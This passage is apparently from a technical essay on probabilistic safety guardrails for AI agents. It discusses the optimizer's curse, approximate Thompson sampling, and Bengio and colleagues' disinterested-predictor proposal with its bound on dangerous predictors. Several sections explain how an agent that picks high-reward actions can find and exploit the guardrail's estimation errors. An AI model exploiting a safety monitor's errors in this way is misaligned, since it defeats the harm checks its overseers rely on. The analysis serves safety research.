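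An agent can find the guardrail's mistakes without looking for them. Suppose it considers 900 safe actions and 100 dangerous ones, and the dangerous ones have higher rewards, as in the exploding bandit. If it chose at random among the actions the guardrail allows, it would pick a dangerous one about once in 900 times. If it always takes the allowed action with the highest reward, it picks a dangerous one whenever the guardrail allows any, which happens with probability 0.63.

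Errors that are not independent may be harder to find, but an agent that finds one can exploit many similar ones. Bengio and colleagues mention adversarial attacks, in which small, deliberate changes to an input mislead a neural network. They ask how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

Decision analysts know a milder form of this problem as the optimizer's curse. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85. Smith and Winkler corrected some of their other figures in 2007 because of a simulation error, but the main pattern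 remained that the expected disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart.

For a guardrail, the corresponding mistake is to trust the lowest estimate of harm. Suppose 1,000 actions each have a true harm probability of 0.1, and the estimated log odds have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the lowest estimate is about 3.2 below the true log odds, which corresponds to an estimated harm probability of about 0.004. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.01 would probably allow that action.

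Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior. If the true log odds also vary between actions with a standard deviation of 1, this moves every estimate halfway back towards the average. A computed posterior average needs this correction, but an exact one doesn't, because it is already the expected value given all the data, whichever action the agent picks. The correction also assumes that the agent has no other information about the errors. An agent that has learned where the estimator fails will choose actions whose estimates are further off than the correction allows for.

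### Thompson sampling from a slightly wrong posterior

Errors in the posterior can also affect what a decision maker learns. In *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019) studied a bandit algorithm that draws its hypotheses from an approximate posterior whose error stays below a fixed limit in every round. With exact Thompson sampling, the average loss per round shrinks to zero. They proved that with the approximate posterior it can stay above zero forever, however small the limit is.

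The error was measured with a family of divergences that includes the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions, KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p), where p is the exact posterior and q is the approximation. KL(q‖p) can be small even when q misses a region where p has some probability, and KL(p‖q) can be small even when q puts some probability where p has almost none.

In the first case, the approximation gives a little too much weight to hypotheses that favour the worse of two arms. If the divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation can be as large as 0.01 nats, the algorithm can pull the worse arm in about 1 per cent of rounds forever, even after the exact posterior has practically ruled out those hypotheses. If each pull of that arm kills with probability 0.02, an operator who keeps restarting the system would see about one death per 5,000 rounds.

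In the second, the approximation leaves out every hypothesis that favours the better arm. If the prior gives these hypotheses a total weight of 0.01, the divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats. Yet the algorithm always pulls the worse arm. If that arm's payoffs carry no information about which arm is better, the error never changes, and neither does the posterior probability that the worse arm is better. Ordinary Thompson sampling avoids this because it keeps drawing the true hypothesis from time to time.

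Phan and colleagues also simulated two arms with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 and a prior that wrongly favoured the second. One approximation multiplied the standard deviation of the posterior by 4.5, and the other by 0.3. Over 100 rounds, both lost more reward than exact Thompson sampling. The wide approximation explored too much, and the narrow one mostly pulled the worse arm.

Random exploration can correct the narrow kind of error. In each round, the algorithm pulls a random arm with a small probability that shrinks over time, but slowly enough that it tries every arm infinitely often. Under standard conditions on the rewards, the exact posterior then concentrates on the truth. If the divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior stays below a fixed limit, even a large one, the approximation must also concentrate on the truth. In simulations with 50 arms, the random pulls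 reduced the losses of two common approximation methods but did not help the wide approximation, which already explored too much.

Pulling arms at random is a worse remedy when the goal is safety than when it is reward, because a random pull may be fatal. Phan and colleagues leave open whether someone who can't compute the posterior should use approximate Thompson sampling or a method that needs no posterior.

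*Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2024) extends the earlier analysis to linear bandits, in which an arm's average reward is a weighted sum of its features. It confirms that limiting one divergence is not enough, and proves that under a stronger assumption about the approximation, regret bounds grow at the same rate as with exact inference, even if the error is large.

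Bounding the Kullback-Leibler divergence in both directions would exclude both failures above. The first makes the divergence from the approximation to the exact posterior grow without bound, and the second makes the divergence in the other direction infinite. Weights that are all correct within a factor 1 ± ε satisfy both bounds. With such weights, the algorithm draws the true hypothesis with probability at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) times its exact posterior probability, so the earlier argument for Thompson sampling still works.

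### A guardrail that uses the average

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network, the predictor, to estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. They no longer try to find the most pessimistic plausible hypothesis. Its guardrail compares the probability of harm from releasing an answer with the probability of harm from withholding it, and both are posterior averages.

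This change makes missed hypotheses less important. If an approximation leaves out hypotheses with a total weight of 0.001, the average changes by at most 0.001, whereas the plausible-set estimate in the drug example fell from 0.8 to zero. But even with every hypothesis included, the average in that example was only 0.0008, so it would not have protected a patient for whom the rival hypothesis is true. The 2026 paper's definition of safety allows this because it is relative to the posterior, not the truth.

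However, its guardrail compares log odds, so missed hypotheses still matter when harm is rare. If the probability of harm is 0.0001 when an answer is withheld and 0.0009 when it is released, the log odds rise by about 2.2. Leaving out a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 could hide that entire increase.

The paper also replaces the i.i.d. assumption with the assumption that every future event follows the same causal mechanism as some past event. This excludes, for example, a hypothesis under which a drug's chemistry changes next year. The data can still fail to identify the mechanism. If nobody has taken a new drug, its effects may be as uncertain as they were under the prior.

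Bengio and colleagues assume that as training continues, the predictor's error exceeds a shrinking margin on a vanishing share of the queries it receives in use. This is weaker than bounding the error for every action, but it still implies that confident mistakes become rare. For example, if the predictor assigns harm a probability below 0.05 when the posterior probability is above 0.1, its error is more than 0.05, and errors that large eventually occur on almost no queries.

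The paper acknowledges that some queries may still get confidently wrong answers, and an agent that searches for mistakes will make those queries more often. The assumption then has to cover the agent's choice of queries, so the predictor must be accurate even where the agent expects it to fail. The paper leaves adversarial queries to future work. It recommends safety margins and withholding answers when the approximation error is large, but doesn't say how to measure that error.

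### The risk of training a dangerous predictor

A predictor that has not reached the exact posterior could, in principle, have errors that together make a disaster possible. Theorem 5.26 of the 2026 paper bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log odds of a specified harm, as determined by the exact posterior, by more than a set limit compared with never answering.

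The argument treats training as a random process, since it starts from random settings:

1. Sort all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, a measure of disagreement with the exact posterior that is zero only if they agree completely.
2. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training.
3. Let C be a number such that training never multiplies the share of dangerous predictors in any band by more than C.
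4. At every stage of training, the share in each band is then at most C · R. The total probability of a dangerous predictor is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C · R.

For example, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. Training may move from one band to another without affecting the bound.

Bengio and colleagues require C to exist, and the proof then takes only a few lines. The result is useful only if C · R is small, which they argue for but do not prove. They say nobody can compute C or R directly in practice.

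The argument for a small C is that training rewards the predictor only for agreeing with the posterior for a fixed set of data, and never for what happens after the system releases its answers. Training therefore does not directly favour dangerous predictors, though they could still become more common by accident if they share some feature that it does favour.

The argument for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In the paper's example, a chatbot could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If each mistake had a probability of 0.01 and all were independent, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This calculation is an illustration, and the paper does not assume independence. In a neural network, a single false belief, such as that flattery is always harmless, might cause all 10,000 mistakes. According to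 an appendix, the argument weakens if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes.

An agent that searches for the predictor's errors weakens the argument further. The errors then don't need to be coordinated, because the agent can pick out scattered ones and combine them. Many ordinary, imperfect predictors might then count as dangerous, so R might not be small.

Researchers could test a claim that R is small by training many predictors and looking for dangerous ones with similar losses. Bengio and colleagues note that finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

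The safety argument also assumes that the exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail. Checking each answer separately doesn't establish this, because many small risks can add up. Under this assumption and the accuracy assumption, the paper gives a simpler result, without C or R, that the system's risk approaches that of the exact posterior as training continues. This result doesn't cover a predictor used before training has gone far enough.

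### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast can affect the event it is about. Suppose that publishing a forecast probability q of a fuel shortage makes drivers fill their tanks, so that the probability of a shortage becomes 0.1 + 0.6q. Without this effect the probability would be 0.1, but publishing a forecast of 0.1 raises it to 0.16. Only a forecast of 0.25 is correct after publication. Bengio and colleagues ask for forecasts of this kind, which still match the predictor's estimate after accounting for their publication.

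More than one forecast may be correct once published. If a bank fails with probability 0.05 when the published forecast of failure is below 0.5, and with probability 0.9 otherwise, then forecasts of 0.05 and 0.9 are both correct. There may also be no correct forecast. If drivers avoid a road only when the forecast probability of a traffic jam is at least 0.5, and this lowers the true probability from 0.8 to 0.2, then every forecast below 0.5 is too low and every other forecast is too high.

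Choosing between the two forecasts about the bank determines what happens to it. The paper therefore leaves the choice to the program around the predictor, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower probability of harm. If no forecast is correct once published, the program can release one that is as close to correct as possible. For the traffic jam, a forecast of 0.5 is off by 0.3.

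During training, the predictor learns to answer questions about what would happen if the system released a given forecast, but the actual results of its forecasts never affect that round of training. Developers may add those results to the data for a later predictor, but they must not use the accuracy of released forecasts to choose between versions of the predictor, because that would favor a version that made its own forecasts come true.
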